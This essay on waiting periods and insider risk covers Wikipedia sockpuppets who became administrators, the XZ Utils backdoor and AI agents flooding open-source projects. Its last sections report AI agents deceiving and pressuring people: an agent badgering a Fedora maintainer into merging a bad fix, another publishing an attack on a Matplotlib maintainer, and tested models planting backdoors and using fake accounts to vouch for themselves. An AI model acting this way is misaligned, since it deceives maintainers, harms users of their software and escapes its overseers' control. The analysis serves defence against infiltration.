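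WhatamIdoing replied that finding the several accounts someone is using now is often more important than connecting one of them to a ban months ago. If a banned user returns with five accounts, all five leave fresh logs, and a checkuser can link them to each other without any record of the original. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It limits sockpuppetry to accounts that one person operates during the same period, and classes an account as ban evasion if the person created it only after losing an earlier one.

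This reply works against someone who runs several accounts from the same connection, but not against a disciplined person who returns with only one, because there is no second live account to compare it with. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) reports that moderators often lack tools to tell whether a misbehaving account belongs to somebody they have already banned. The objection is most serious for patient insiders, who are more likely to be disciplined in this way.

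Two other replies are more persuasive. Checkusers may keep information on known abusers for longer than 90 days if they have a good reason, but they must decide to before the logs expire. And, as Dirk Beetstra observed, careful abusers can already outlast the logs under the present rule by taking three months over the 500 edits, and the longer wait would force careless ones to do the same.

WhatamIdoing also noted that ten editors without checkuser access had mostly opposed the proposal on these grounds, while neither of the two checkusers who had commented called it a problem for their work. One of them, Barkeep49, then explained that this was uncertainty rather than approval. Barkeep49 suspected that a longer wait would lead to more "sleepers", accounts that people create and leave unused until they need them. Some participants preferred a 60-day trial, which would have kept the wait inside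 the retention period. Others wanted the Foundation to keep logs for longer, but RoySmith, the other checkuser, thought that extremely unlikely because the Foundation's board would probably have to decide it.

### More time or more edits

Several opponents wanted to raise the number of edits required, not the number of days. Black Kite suggested 750 or even 1,000 edits with the same 30-day wait. Beetstra argued that if banned users were willing to make 500 good edits before causing trouble, Wikipedia might as well get 1,000 or 2,000 out of them. Sean.hoyland sometimes thought of the rule as "a pay-to-play scheme that benefits Wikipedia". That benefit would answer Friedman and Resnick's complaint that time-consuming registration is wasteful.

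The rule depends on the edits being useful. WhatamIdoing expected people with many sockpuppets to run a script that makes minor corrections, and to leave it running a little longer if the required number of edits went up. Honest editors would find the increase much harder, because about a third of those who have made 500 edits have not made 1,000. Elliptical Reasoning, a newer editor, argued for raising whichever requirement is easy for honest people and difficult for everyone else, and thought that on Wikipedia this was time. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might require more work instead, because its engineers do the work anyway but the wait burdens the company.

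However, scripts are easier to notice when they work quickly. Making 500 edits in 30 days takes an average of one every hour and a half. Over 90 days it takes one about every four hours, and Beetstra warned that this slower pace would make scripted editing less visible. Another editor, Newslinger, thought that a higher edit count would make it more obvious, since more edits give other people more to examine. If a wait is meant for observing someone, its length in days is a poor measure of how much others can observe, because a longer wait can spread the same edits more thinly.

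Beetstra also wanted administrators to grant the status early to newcomers who could make a good case for it, and opened the controls to promote Elliptical Reasoning but stopped before doing so. Granting it early would reduce the burden on honest people but bring back the risks of human approval.

The Arbitration Committee had already voted on a 90-day rule in a case about the Arab–Israeli conflict. Daniel, a committee member, said opponents mostly thought the decision belonged to the wider community. The committee did adopt a limit that, unlike a longer wait, can restrain someone who passed the gate years ago. Bri (2025) reported in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* that an editor under this sanction may make no more than a third of their edits in the restricted topic in any 30-day period.

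### Bought accounts and dormant ones

An abuser may be able to buy an aged account instead of waiting. RoySmith said that a "thriving black market" exists in aged Wikipedia accounts, and quoted an advertisement from someone who wanted to buy one with extended confirmed status, a good history and preferably administrator rights. Thryduulf, another participant, replied that the advertisement showed demand but not that anyone had such accounts to sell. Thryduulf knew of a few administrator accounts that outsiders had taken over, but of none that had been sold. The advertisement is thin evidence for a thriving market, and it gives no indication of prices.

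If the trade in accounts is real, an attacker never has to pay more to pass the gate than the market price of an account that has already passed. A longer wait would do little to raise that price in the short run, because determined operators create accounts in bulk and often store them for years, according to RoySmith. At a company, the nearest equivalent to buying an account is recruiting one of its long-serving employees.

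RoySmith thought it would be more useful to remove the status from dormant accounts. Under Thryduulf's version, an account with no edits for 12 months would lose its status and have to meet both thresholds again from zero. This would make stored accounts less useful and limit the damage if someone stole an old account. WhatamIdoing objected that it would achieve little if administrators returned the status to anyone who asked. RoySmith accepted that the bar would be low but expected people to watch whoever asked. jp×g considered it one more arbitrary barrier. Editors did not adopt the proposal.

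Software developers have tried milder versions. By 2014 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had noticed spam accounts on its wiki that created no pages until months after registration. Mozilla's *Create autopromote group and setting for inactive users* describes a setting that would put accounts in an "inactive" group if they were more than about six months old and had made fewer than five edits.

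In May 2026, Wikipedia's engineers changed the first step, autoconfirmed status, so that the four days run from an account's first edit instead of its registration, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconfigure autoconfirmed group so that account age is counted from first edit*. Until then, the owner of an unused account that was at least four days old could make 10 edits and become autoconfirmed within minutes, before anyone had time to check the edits. The engineers left extended confirmed status unchanged so that they could first see how the new rule worked.

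The 90-day proposal had failed by then. Within four days of its opening, about two dozen editors had opposed it and only two had supported it as written. Editors discussed the question again in 2026, in 163 comments from 74 people, and the discussion closed on 4 August. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that editors kept both sets of thresholds, and that the closer noted a general lack of evidence for changing them. Editors agreed that the waiting period should start at the first edit. *Extended confirmed users*, from Moegirlpedia, a Chinese-language wiki about anime and games, describes a stricter rule of 500 edits and 90 days from the first edit.

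For extended confirmed status, counting the 30 days from the first edit rather than from registration matters most for accounts that have never edited. Under the old method, someone could register an account, leave it unused for a year, then run 500 scripted edits in an afternoon and qualify immediately. Under the new method, the account must have a public editing record for at least 30 days, which gives others time to examine it. But the owner can still start the 30 days with one harmless edit on the day of registration, then leave the account unused for the rest of the year.

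## Banned Wikipedia users who returned and sought administrator rights

An account with extended confirmed status can edit most protected articles, but only administrators can protect or unprotect them. Administrators are volunteers who can also delete pages, read deleted material, and block people from editing. They enforce the rules against sockpuppets, so a banned user who became an administrator could block opponents and unblock friends. The English Wikipedia had 497 active administrators at the end of 2022, according to The Signpost (2023).

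Editors choose administrators by public review. A candidate answers questions on a page where other editors support, oppose or stay neutral, and explain why. Candidates now need extended confirmed status, which takes at least 30 days and 500 edits, but many voters set their own, higher minimum. One editor started editing in early 2019, sought administrator rights in mid-2020 and applied for a more sensitive role in late 2021. An election commentary on Wikipedia remarked that he had gained permissions "relatively quickly". The review is therefore an informal time gate that also requires demonstrated work and human approval.

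### Eostrix

The Wikimedia Foundation banned a user called Icewhiz from all its sites, according to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2021). The Eostrix account appeared in October 2019 and had made 22,000 edits two years later, when two respected editors nominated it for administrator. *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021), Wikipedia's record of the vote, shows 123 editors in favour, one against and two neutral after less than three days of voting.

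The Arbitration Committee then blocked the account. In *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard/Archive 13*, the committee said that "private evidence", some of it from the checkuser tool, showed that Eostrix was a sockpuppet of Icewhiz. Artoria2e5 and colleagues report that the decision was not unanimous and that the public has seen little of the evidence. Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny the allegation, and someone claiming to be Eostrix denied it. Members of a discussion site noticed that both accounts wrote "all be it" for "albeit". Few editors questioned the decision, but outsiders cannot check it.

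### What 123 supporters saw

Eostrix had spent two years patrolling new articles, reporting vandals and offensive usernames, and helping to investigate other people's sockpuppets. HJ Mitchell, the main nominator, called the reports "flawless". When Eostrix first asked for a nomination early in 2021, HJ Mitchell suggested getting more experience first, especially in writing articles, and Eostrix did so and came back. This was good advice for an honest candidate, but it also let an infiltrator learn what the approvers still wanted to see.

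Eostrix's record may have taken less work than it appeared to. In the comments on the article by Artoria2e5 and colleagues, John Broughton allowed two minutes an edit and estimated that Eostrix had spent more than 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Onceinawhile replied that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles and that 84% of those were automated. The remaining 1,429 would have taken about 48 hours. That estimate leaves out reports and discussions, so the true figure is probably between the two.

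Reviewers mostly praised Eostrix's competence. Several singled out long, careful answers about which subjects deserve an article, and Girth Summit, the other nominator, said that Eostrix had "achieved a lot in a short space of time". If the committee was right, Eostrix was not new to Wikipedia. An experienced editor under a new name is at least as likely as an honest beginner to know the rules well after two years, so this knowledge was not evidence against Eostrix being a sockpuppet. It may have been slight evidence for it, like making 500 edits in the first month, though most fast learners are presumably honest.

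A voter called TrangaBellam asked Eostrix for examples of disputes over article content, judged the answer to be "routine bland editing", and stayed neutral because Eostrix had never been tested in a real dispute. Another editor replied that bland people make the best administrators. That may be true, but a patient insider would also try to be bland. The only opposing voter objected that Eostrix had created just nine articles, on rather specialised subjects.

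None of the voters asked whether Eostrix had edited under another name. When accepting the nomination, Eostrix had volunteered that they had registered no other accounts, and the review had no means of testing this. The rules are firmer for Arbitration Committee candidates, who must disclose every earlier or alternate account, either publicly or to the committee, according to *Arbitration Committee Elections December 2021/Candidates* (2021). But that rule also relies on candidates to tell the truth.

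Not all of the 123 supporters had examined the record independently. About 20 gave the nominators' reputation as a reason, and some of them said they had never come across Eostrix. One supporter was reassured that the nominators and more than 85 earlier voters had found nothing wrong. Users with relevant expertise also missed the problem. The committee had appointed five new checkusers on 14 October, the day HJ Mitchell wrote the nomination. One of them was Girth Summit, and two others voted in support. *Ruined temples for posterity to ponder over* (JPxG, 2024) reports that another supporter, Malnadach, who had "no concerns", was later found to be a banned user too.

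### How the committee found out

Beeblebrox, the arbitrator who announced the block, said that Eostrix would probably have succeeded if one committee member had not "doggedly pursued this for quite some time". On this account, the suspicion came from a separate investigation that was already under way when Eostrix stood for administrator, and the review of the candidacy only made it urgent. A longer wait would have given that arbitrator more time, but it would have achieved little if nobody had been investigating.

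The technical evidence is also unlikely to have come from a routine comparison with the banned account, because connection logs are kept for only 90 days. Any logs Icewhiz left before Eostrix appeared would have expired by early 2020. Checkusers must have either kept some records for longer or compared Eostrix with accounts that Icewhiz used later.

After the block, several editors suggested running a technical check on every candidate. Others objected that this would invade privacy, until someone pointed out that Wikipedia already uses checkuser data to verify election results. The objectors then argued that a check would not have exposed Eostrix, and that the results mean little unless there is already reason for suspicion.

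Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 2,000 candidates are banned users, and a routine check correctly links three of them to their old accounts. If the check also wrongly links 1% of the honest candidates to somebody else, it flags about 20 of them, so about 87% of the flagged candidates are innocent. This is a good argument against rejecting people automatically, but a weaker one against using the check to decide whom to investigate further.

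Checkuser evidence has misled the committee before. In November 2022 it removed the rights of an administrator called Stephen, because someone had harassed an editor from an internet address that only Stephen's account was known to have used. About three weeks later it accepted his explanation that he was not responsible and restored his rights.

### Lourdes

Lourdes went further than Eostrix by becoming an administrator. The person behind the account had been one before, under the name Wifione. The Wikipedian's *The Top 10 Wikipedia Stories of 2023 (Part 1)* says that in 2015 other editors caught Wifione doing paid editing for an Indian education company, and that Wifione was blocked indefinitely. The person therefore already knew how administrators work when seeking the rights again as Lourdes.

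Lourdes claimed to be a musician. According to the headline of a Spanish article that The Signpost (2023) points to, the editor spent years pretending to be the singer Russian Red. Wikipedia lets administrators remain pseudonymous, so Lourdes did not have to prove the story. Friedman and Resnick's remedy, an identifier that each person can obtain only once, would have made it much harder for Wifione to return as Lourdes.

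Lourdes's second period as an administrator lasted at least a year, from October 2022 or earlier until late 2023. In October 2022, an administrator called Athaenara posted an offensive comment opposing another candidate for administrator. A colleague blocked Athaenara's account, assuming that someone had broken into it, and Lourdes then unblocked it.

TheresNoTime, a checkuser, suspected that Lourdes and Athaenara were working together and ran a check on Lourdes. TheresNoTime had co-nominated the candidate whom Athaenara opposed, and the Arbitration Committee removed TheresNoTime's checkuser rights mainly because of this involvement. JPxG notes that TheresNoTime was right to distrust Lourdes, although nobody knew about Wifione at the time.

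A check on the right person had therefore failed to expose them. Wifione's logs from 2015 would have expired years earlier, unless someone had deliberately kept them. The committee had good reason to restrict checks by people involved in a dispute, since a checkuser could otherwise search an opponent's private data. But its decision also took a tool away from the person who had come closest to catching Lourdes, and may have made other checkusers more reluctant to examine an administrator.

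About a year later, Lourdes began causing trouble. When other editors objected, Lourdes announced that they were a user who had been banned years earlier, blocked their own account and disappeared. Neither the public review nor the technical check had caught them. If they had behaved well and said nothing, they might still be an administrator.

### What administrators can damage

Most of what an administrator does is easy to reverse. Wikipedia logs every block, deletion and change of protection, and any other administrator can undo them. When Lourdes unblocked Athaenara, other administrators could see who had done it and block the account again. Athaenara confirmed writing the comment and lost administrator rights within days.

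However, an administrator who has read a deleted page cannot be made to forget it. Eostrix told voters that seeing deleted contributions would help in "detecting abuse patterns between accounts". A banned user could study the same patterns to avoid detection. Eostrix also described dealing with pages on which children had revealed personal information. Administrators can usually still read such pages after deletion, which is a serious risk if an administrator was previously banned for harassment.

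The disputes that sockpuppets start can also do lasting harm. Malnadach, who was not an administrator, ran an automated program that made large numbers of small formatting corrections. Scottywong, an administrator for eleven years, thought the program wasteful and mocked Malnadach's username, which was in a non-Latin script. The committee removed Scottywong's rights for misconduct, even though Malnadach had been exposed as a banned user while the case was open. Scottywong's last act as an administrator was to block his own account permanently. He was responsible for what he wrote, but Wikipedia still lost an experienced administrator over a quarrel with a banned user.

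One of Eostrix's supporters, North8000, proposed a form of graduated access in which, for a few years, Eostrix would not discipline established editors or handle the most contentious disputes. This would have delayed a new administrator's use of the more dangerous powers. But North8000 wanted the limits to be informal, so they would have depended on Eostrix's restraint, and an infiltrator would probably have respected them only until breaking them was worth the risk.

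An intruder can also avoid the review altogether by stealing the account of an administrator who passed it years earlier. The Signpost describes how, in November 2021, somebody obtained the login details of Epbr123, an administrator who had made only about 50 edits since 2013, and used the account to post something highly offensive in the article on George Floyd. Three arbitrators supported an emergency removal of the account's rights.

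### When the reviewers are compromised

Public review also depends on people reporting the sockpuppets they know about. In 2009 an administrator called Law was found to be a sockpuppet of the user the_undertow. Lokshin (2009) reports in *Law affair* that numerous administrators and at least one member of the Arbitration Committee had apparently known. The affair began with what looked like a routine complaint, after Law unblocked an editor whom another administrator had blocked. Requiring a longer record would not have solved this problem, because some of the people responsible for enforcing the rules seem to have known already and kept quiet.

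Two administrators may also be less independent than they look. In 2023 editors accused Mark Ironie and CorbieVreccan, both administrators, of supporting each other in disputes despite a conflict of interest. The two replied that the committee had known about their situation for years and not considered it a problem. Both gave up their rights, and the committee ruled that Wikipedia would treat them as a single user. In two-person authorisation, a second approval adds little if the two approvers are working together, so whoever assigns them needs to know how they are connected.

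Wikipedia vets people more carefully for its two most sensitive roles, checkuser and oversight, whose holders can hide information even from administrators. In late 2023, according to *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard*, candidates filled out a questionnaire, the committee and existing holders vetted them, and the community then had 10 days to comment. Unlike most voters, existing holders know what abuse of these tools looks like. But the vetting can be brief, and in 2020 the committee allowed only four days for it. Arbitrators can also receive both tools when they take office, so a popular infiltrator could get them by winning an election.

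The Wikimedia Foundation can investigate from outside the community, which helps if local volunteers are compromised or intimidated. In December 2022 the Arbitration Committee announced that the Foundation's disinformation team had warned it about continuing disruption of articles on Iranian politics. The Signpost reported soon afterwards that the Foundation had banned six Persian Wikipedia editors, among others. One of the banned editors had softened descriptions of the Saudi government's detention of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Such edits do not require administrator rights, so the bans are better evidence that outsiders can intervene than that anyone had captured a trusted role.

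Nobody knows how many Wikipedia administrators are undetected banned users. Law and Lourdes drew attention by using their powers in a dispute, and a persistent arbitrator happened to investigate Eostrix. A banned user who avoided disputes and did useful work would be much harder to find. Some may have returned only because they enjoy editing, and might do no harm. The public review may also have deterred other banned users from applying, but they would leave no record either.

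## The XZ Utils backdoor: more than two years of useful contributions

Open-source software projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers. A project's maintainers decide which changes to keep, and a contributor who does good work for long enough may become a maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan became a maintainer of XZ Utils this way. In February 2024, 28 months after submitting a first change, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

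### Why a small compression library mattered

XZ Utils shrinks files to save space. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and for years he maintained the software alone, without pay. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two popular Linux distributions (ready-made versions of the operating system), used it.

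The attacker's target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH does not need XZ Utils, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which starts and stops programs on many Linux machines. Systemd's library loaded the XZ library, so code in XZ Utils could run inside OpenSSH. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in.

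XZ Utils was also presumably much easier to take over than OpenSSH, because an infiltrator had to convince only one overworked volunteer. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, describe a single developer and about ten active people in the project's chat channel.

### From first contribution to altered release

The dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), a reconstruction based mainly on public emails and code records.

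| Date | Event | Months since first contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan offers a first, harmless change | 0 |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin accepts a change by Jia Tan | 3 |
| 22 April to 22 June 2022 | Other accounts press Collin to work faster or hand over control | 6 to 8 |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly, which shows that they have commit access | 14 |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan makes their first release | 17 |
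| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan makes the first release with the backdoor | 28 |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan makes a second altered release | 28 |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund alerts Debian and other distributions | 29 |

Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to December 2022, three months earlier than Cox does.

Most of Jia Tan's work in this period was useful, and only eight commits (recorded sets of changes) were malicious. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* counts more than 500 patches to several projects, and *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of Jia Tan's contributions to XZ Utils are still in the code. Przymus and Durieux found that documentation and translations made up more of the work than code did. Such work attracts little scrutiny but still adds to a contributor's record.

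The authority to make releases was especially valuable because distributions usually built XZ Utils from an archive that a maintainer had assembled and signed, rather than directly from the public code. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed both altered archives. Most of the backdoor was disguised in the public code, but it was harmless there because only the archives contained the part that activated it.

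### What time bought and what pressure bought

Jia Tan had been contributing for almost six months, and Collin had accepted four of their patches, when an account called Jigar Kumar made the first complaint, that another of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting. In May an account called Dennis Ens asked whether a related project was still maintained. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

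The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby. Ens told him to be aware of his limits and suggested passing part of the work to someone else. On 29 June, Collin described Jia Tan, who had sent their first patch eight months earlier, as "practically a co-maintainer already".

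Cox thinks the complaining accounts were probably fakes created to get Jia Tan more control, and that they succeeded. Their email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that encryption keys for some of the supporting accounts were at most a few days old when the accounts first posted, though an account can be older than its current key.

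Over time, Collin had gathered some evidence about Jia Tan by reading their code, discussing it with them and seeing that they were reliable. The complaints added no evidence about Jia Tan, but they made it more unpleasant to keep waiting. This pressure probably shortened the wait, though it is hard to tell by how much. Collin needed help and had few other volunteers, so he might have promoted Jia Tan anyway. He also does not seem to have panicked, since he gave Jia Tan commit access about six months after the last complaint.

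Jia Tan spent months earning Collin's trust, but the supporting accounts were strangers to him and could influence his decision as soon as they appeared. An organisation that makes candidates wait should also check how long the people recommending them have been involved.

After gaining commit access, Jia Tan waited another 14 months before using it to attack. Like the enemy in Sobel's model, they behaved well until the stakes were high. Some of the delay was probably preparation. In June 2023 an account called Hans Jansen contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on, though the change was useful in itself. Przymus and Durieux also point out that the altered releases came shortly before new versions of Red Hat's and Debian's systems.

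The pressure resumed when the backdoor was ready. In March 2024 Jansen asked Debian to adopt the second altered release, and other unknown accounts supported the request within about a day. When a Debian contributor objected to making such a large update this way, one of those accounts replied that fixing the software mattered more than a policy debate. Debian updated on 27 March. Jia Tan had also been emailing a Red Hat employee to get the new version into Fedora.

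Jia Tan may not have been an infiltrator. Securelist considers three possibilities: a small team ran the operation, one person ran all the accounts, or others manipulated an honest maintainer in early 2024. The third would make Jia Tan a turned insider, but it is the least convincing because the complaints of 2022 would then have to be a coincidence.

### A gate of one, two or three years

XZ Utils had no formal gate. If it had required a fixed wait before anyone could make a release, the date on which Jia Tan qualified would have depended on when the wait began. Securelist dates Jia Tan's account on GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code, to 26 January 2021, nine months before their first patch for XZ Utils.

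| Length of wait | Counted from account creation | Counted from first patch | Counted from first accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26 January 2022 | 29 October 2022 | 7 February 2023 |
| 2 years | 26 January 2023 | 29 October 2023 | 7 February 2024 |
| 3 years | 26 January 2024 | 29 October 2024 | 7 February 2025 |

Seven of these nine gates would have opened before the first altered release on 24 February 2024. By Cox's dates, a one-year gate would not have delayed Jia Tan's first release. A two-year gate counted from the first patch would have delayed it by seven months but would still have opened four months before the attack. Jia Tan's account would have passed a three-year age requirement four weeks before the attack. Only a three-year wait counted from Jia Tan's contributions would have blocked the altered release, and an attacker who knew the rule could have started earlier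 or waited longer.

A longer delay might have defeated this particular plan by luck. On 29 February 2024 a developer proposed that systemd's library should stop loading the XZ library, and systemd's maintainers accepted the change five days later. The change was part of a general effort to reduce systemd's dependencies, and nobody involved knew about the backdoor. Cox writes that it would apparently have defeated the attack. By October 2024 the route into OpenSSH might have been closed. But Jia Tan was gaining other opportunities. On 20 March Collin proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the XZ code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

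A three-year gate would have been very hard on an honest project. Collin would have had to make every release himself until late 2024, although he had already said he could not keep up. There is little reason to think the extra months would have exposed Jia Tan, since nobody seems to have suspected Jia Tan in the first 28. Przymus and Durieux mention signs that look suspicious in hindsight, such as rapid growth in expertise and a disproportionate amount of time spent on the project, but keen and capable volunteers show the same signs.

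The best argument for a formal gate in this case is that it could have protected Collin from pressure. Harassing him would have been less useful if he could have replied that nobody could become a maintainer before a certain date. But as the only maintainer, he could have waived the rule whenever he liked, so people would have complained about the rule instead.

### Checks on the work instead of the worker

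XZ Utils already had a second reviewer, Collin, for much of Jia Tan's code. Collin's notes on the commits, published on the project's Tukaani website, show that he often corrected Jia Tan's work at the time. He fixed a memory leak in one test, reversed another change after a few days, and sometimes gave in when Jia Tan kept insisting on additions Collin considered useless. He judged the great majority of the commits to be fine. But Jia Tan also introduced a tiny error that disabled a security feature, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed it.

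More reviewers might have caught that error, but no review of the public code could have found the part of the backdoor that was only in the release archives. Two-person authorisation of releases would have helped if the second person had assembled the archive independently and compared the results, but not if they had simply trusted Jia Tan and approved the release.

Outsiders can also alter a release. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes how attackers broke into the servers that distributed vsFTPd and ProFTPD in 2010 and 2011 and replaced the official files with backdoored ones for several days. By waiting so long, Jia Tan gained a legitimate signature on the altered files and, presumably, more time before anyone became suspicious.

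Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains why it is difficult to guard against this by checking that each archive matches the public code. Maintainers often add manuals and other generated files to their archives for convenience, so legitimate archives frequently differ from the code. A simple comparison would raise many false alarms, and people would probably learn to ignore them.

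Reproducible builds are a more precise tool. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it under the same conditions gets the same program, bit for bit. Reproducibility alone would not have exposed the backdoor, because two people who started from the altered archive would have produced the same backdoored library. Malka therefore proposes building the software once from the archive and once from the public code, then comparing the two programs. Harmless additions to the archive, such as manuals, should not make the programs differ.

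He tried this on the second altered release. At first the two libraries were identical, because the backdoor did not activate on NixOS, the distribution he works on. When he imitated one of the conditions the backdoor checked for, the library from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. So the method works only if someone runs it under the conditions the attacker targeted.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) tested a tool that limits which files each stage of a build may use. The tool flagged the files containing the malicious code without any information about how the backdoor worked. The researchers chose the limits after the attack became public, but these were ordinary limits that a careful project might have set anyway.

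These checks would work equally well against a turned insider or a stolen account. An attacker could respond by putting the entire backdoor in the public code, but more people could then notice it.

### How Freund found it

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was using a pre-release version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins were taking too much processing power. He had also seen odd errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both problems to XZ Utils, although he said he was not a security researcher. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the altered XZ Utils library and 0.3 seconds without it.

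The discovery was partly luck, because Freund might never have looked if the backdoor had been half a second faster. Users of Red Hat's distributions had run into memory errors on 4 March, and Jia Tan had given a misleading explanation and quietly fixed the problem. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the planned change to systemd had made the attackers hurry. If he was right, haste could explain some of their mistakes.

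But Freund could follow the problem from one program to another because all the code was open to him. He also had time. Debian had put the first altered release into its "unstable" edition two days after it came out, and into its "testing" edition on 5 March. Freund noted that distributions had mostly adopted the altered versions in pre-release editions. This staged release is a time gate for software rather than people, and it worked better than Jia Tan's long apprenticeship. There was very little to notice during the apprenticeship, but once the altered library was running on people's computers, they could examine the harmful code itself, and someone found it in 33 days.

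### Contribution histories in a fortnight

Jia Tan's 500 or so patches took about two years. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes how legitimate maintainers of Perl software used AI tools to produce pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer can accept. Pull requests and patches are not quite the same unit, but the maintainers produced pull requests roughly 40 times as fast as Jia Tan produced patches. One release shipped with 103 test failures, all of which the maintainers fixed within five days. They already had the trust of their projects, so the example shows only how quickly someone can now produce the work.

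An AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun tested how quickly a newcomer could gain acceptance. According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, it created a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers merged several, some in important projects. The agent then emailed other maintainers to look for work, citing its merged contributions as proof of competence. In CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the security company Socket warns that agents working at this scale could prepare the way for attacks on important software. There is no sign that Kai Gritun intended an attack, and it told at least one maintainer that it was an AI.

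Maintainers are already accepting less from strangers. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared 294 popular projects in 2025 with a projection from the two previous years. Pull requests from one-time contributors were merged 18% less often than projected, while the drop for repeat contributors was about 3%. The merge rate fell much more at OpenClaw, a fast-growing AI project. In *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, Bathija (2026) reports that the project went from two pull requests a week to 3,400 in about two months, while the share merged fell from about 48% to less than 9.3%. Bathija's employer sells AI code review, but the figures are plausible given the volume.

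A high volume of contributions isn't enough to build a good reputation, but an attacker can tolerate many rejections if each attempt takes almost no effort. Cabunoc Mayes, writing on GitHub's blog, points out that clean code and quick replies used to show that a contributor had spent time understanding a project, and that AI can now produce both in seconds. The documentation and translations that filled much of Jia Tan's record would be especially easy to automate. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody earns trust for them, but an attacker would not disclose the tool.

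Automation therefore weakens gates based on work more than gates based on time. An infiltrator might once have needed two years to get 500 patches accepted and could now do it in weeks, but a two-year waiting period still takes two years. Automation also weakens time gates, though. Whoever ran Jia Tan had to put much of their effort into being a helpful colleague for 28 months. If an AI agent can do most of that work, the same operator can maintain a hundred such personas at once and wait for all of them to pass the gate. The first attack would come no sooner, but many more personas could be in a position to carry it out.

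Employers have more protection than open-source projects because they can meet their staff and verify who they are. But an infiltrator who gets hired can still use AI to build an impressive record, so that record is weaker evidence of her ability than it once was.

AI agents can also put pressure on maintainers. *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* (Rudra, 2026) describes an agent operating through a Fedora contributor's apparently hijacked account. When a maintainer objected to its incorrect fix for Fedora's installer, the agent kept replying until the maintainer gave in and merged it. The team later reversed the change, but It's FOSS reports that two related ones had already gone out in a release. In February 2026, another agent responded to a rejection by publishing an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib (Willison,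 2026). Collin dealt with a few hostile accounts over two months, whereas an agent can argue with every maintainer of a project indefinitely.

AI models can combine these tactics. During testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant a backdoor in a real project and used a second account to vouch for itself, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Gooding's *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts for a similar purpose in simulated projects.

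One response is to shut out newcomers completely. RubyGems, which distributes Ruby software, suspended new registrations in May 2026 after an attack that researchers attribute to OpenAI's agents, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). Suspending registrations can stop a flood of new accounts, but it doesn't affect accounts that an attacker created years earlier.

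Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which defences they would be likely to adopt. Stricter automated tests had the most support, at 73%, while 67% would ask contributors to show that they understood their own changes and 58% would flag suspicious submissions by signs such as account age. Only 39% would verify identities or require an endorsement from a trusted member, although doing so would make it much harder to run a hundred personas. Requiring an endorsement would not have stopped Jia Tan, because Collin would gladly have given one.

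Security specialists disagree about how much a contributor's identity should matter. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), several participants assumed that any commit might be malicious, whoever had written it. Participants in a government meeting four months later still considered it important to know who was involved in building the software, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026). *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that reputation remains useful but cannot replace evidence about a particular change. Jia Tan had earned their reputation as a competent and reliable maintainer, and Collin's later review approved almost everything they had written except the backdoor.

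## When trusted employees turn: studies of American and British cases

Whoever ran Jia Tan probably planned the attack from the beginning, but most insiders whom authorities have caught had no such plan when they took their jobs. Some turned only after decades of service, long after any practical gate would have opened. The value of a gate therefore depends partly on how many insiders join as infiltrators and how many turn later.

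### How many meant harm when they joined

*An outsider's perspective on insider risk* cites the British figure of 6% for deliberate infiltration, which comes from the Insider Data Collection Study of April 2013. For that study, CPNI examined cases from the UK and overseas to find out how they happened and what could have prevented them.

The US Defense Department set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center in 1986, after the Navy radioman John Walker was found to have been spying for about 20 years. One of the centre's studies, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), examined 83 people who had removed defence material without permission. Nine of them, or 11%, had sought a particular job in order to take material. The study found no evidence that the other 74 had done so.

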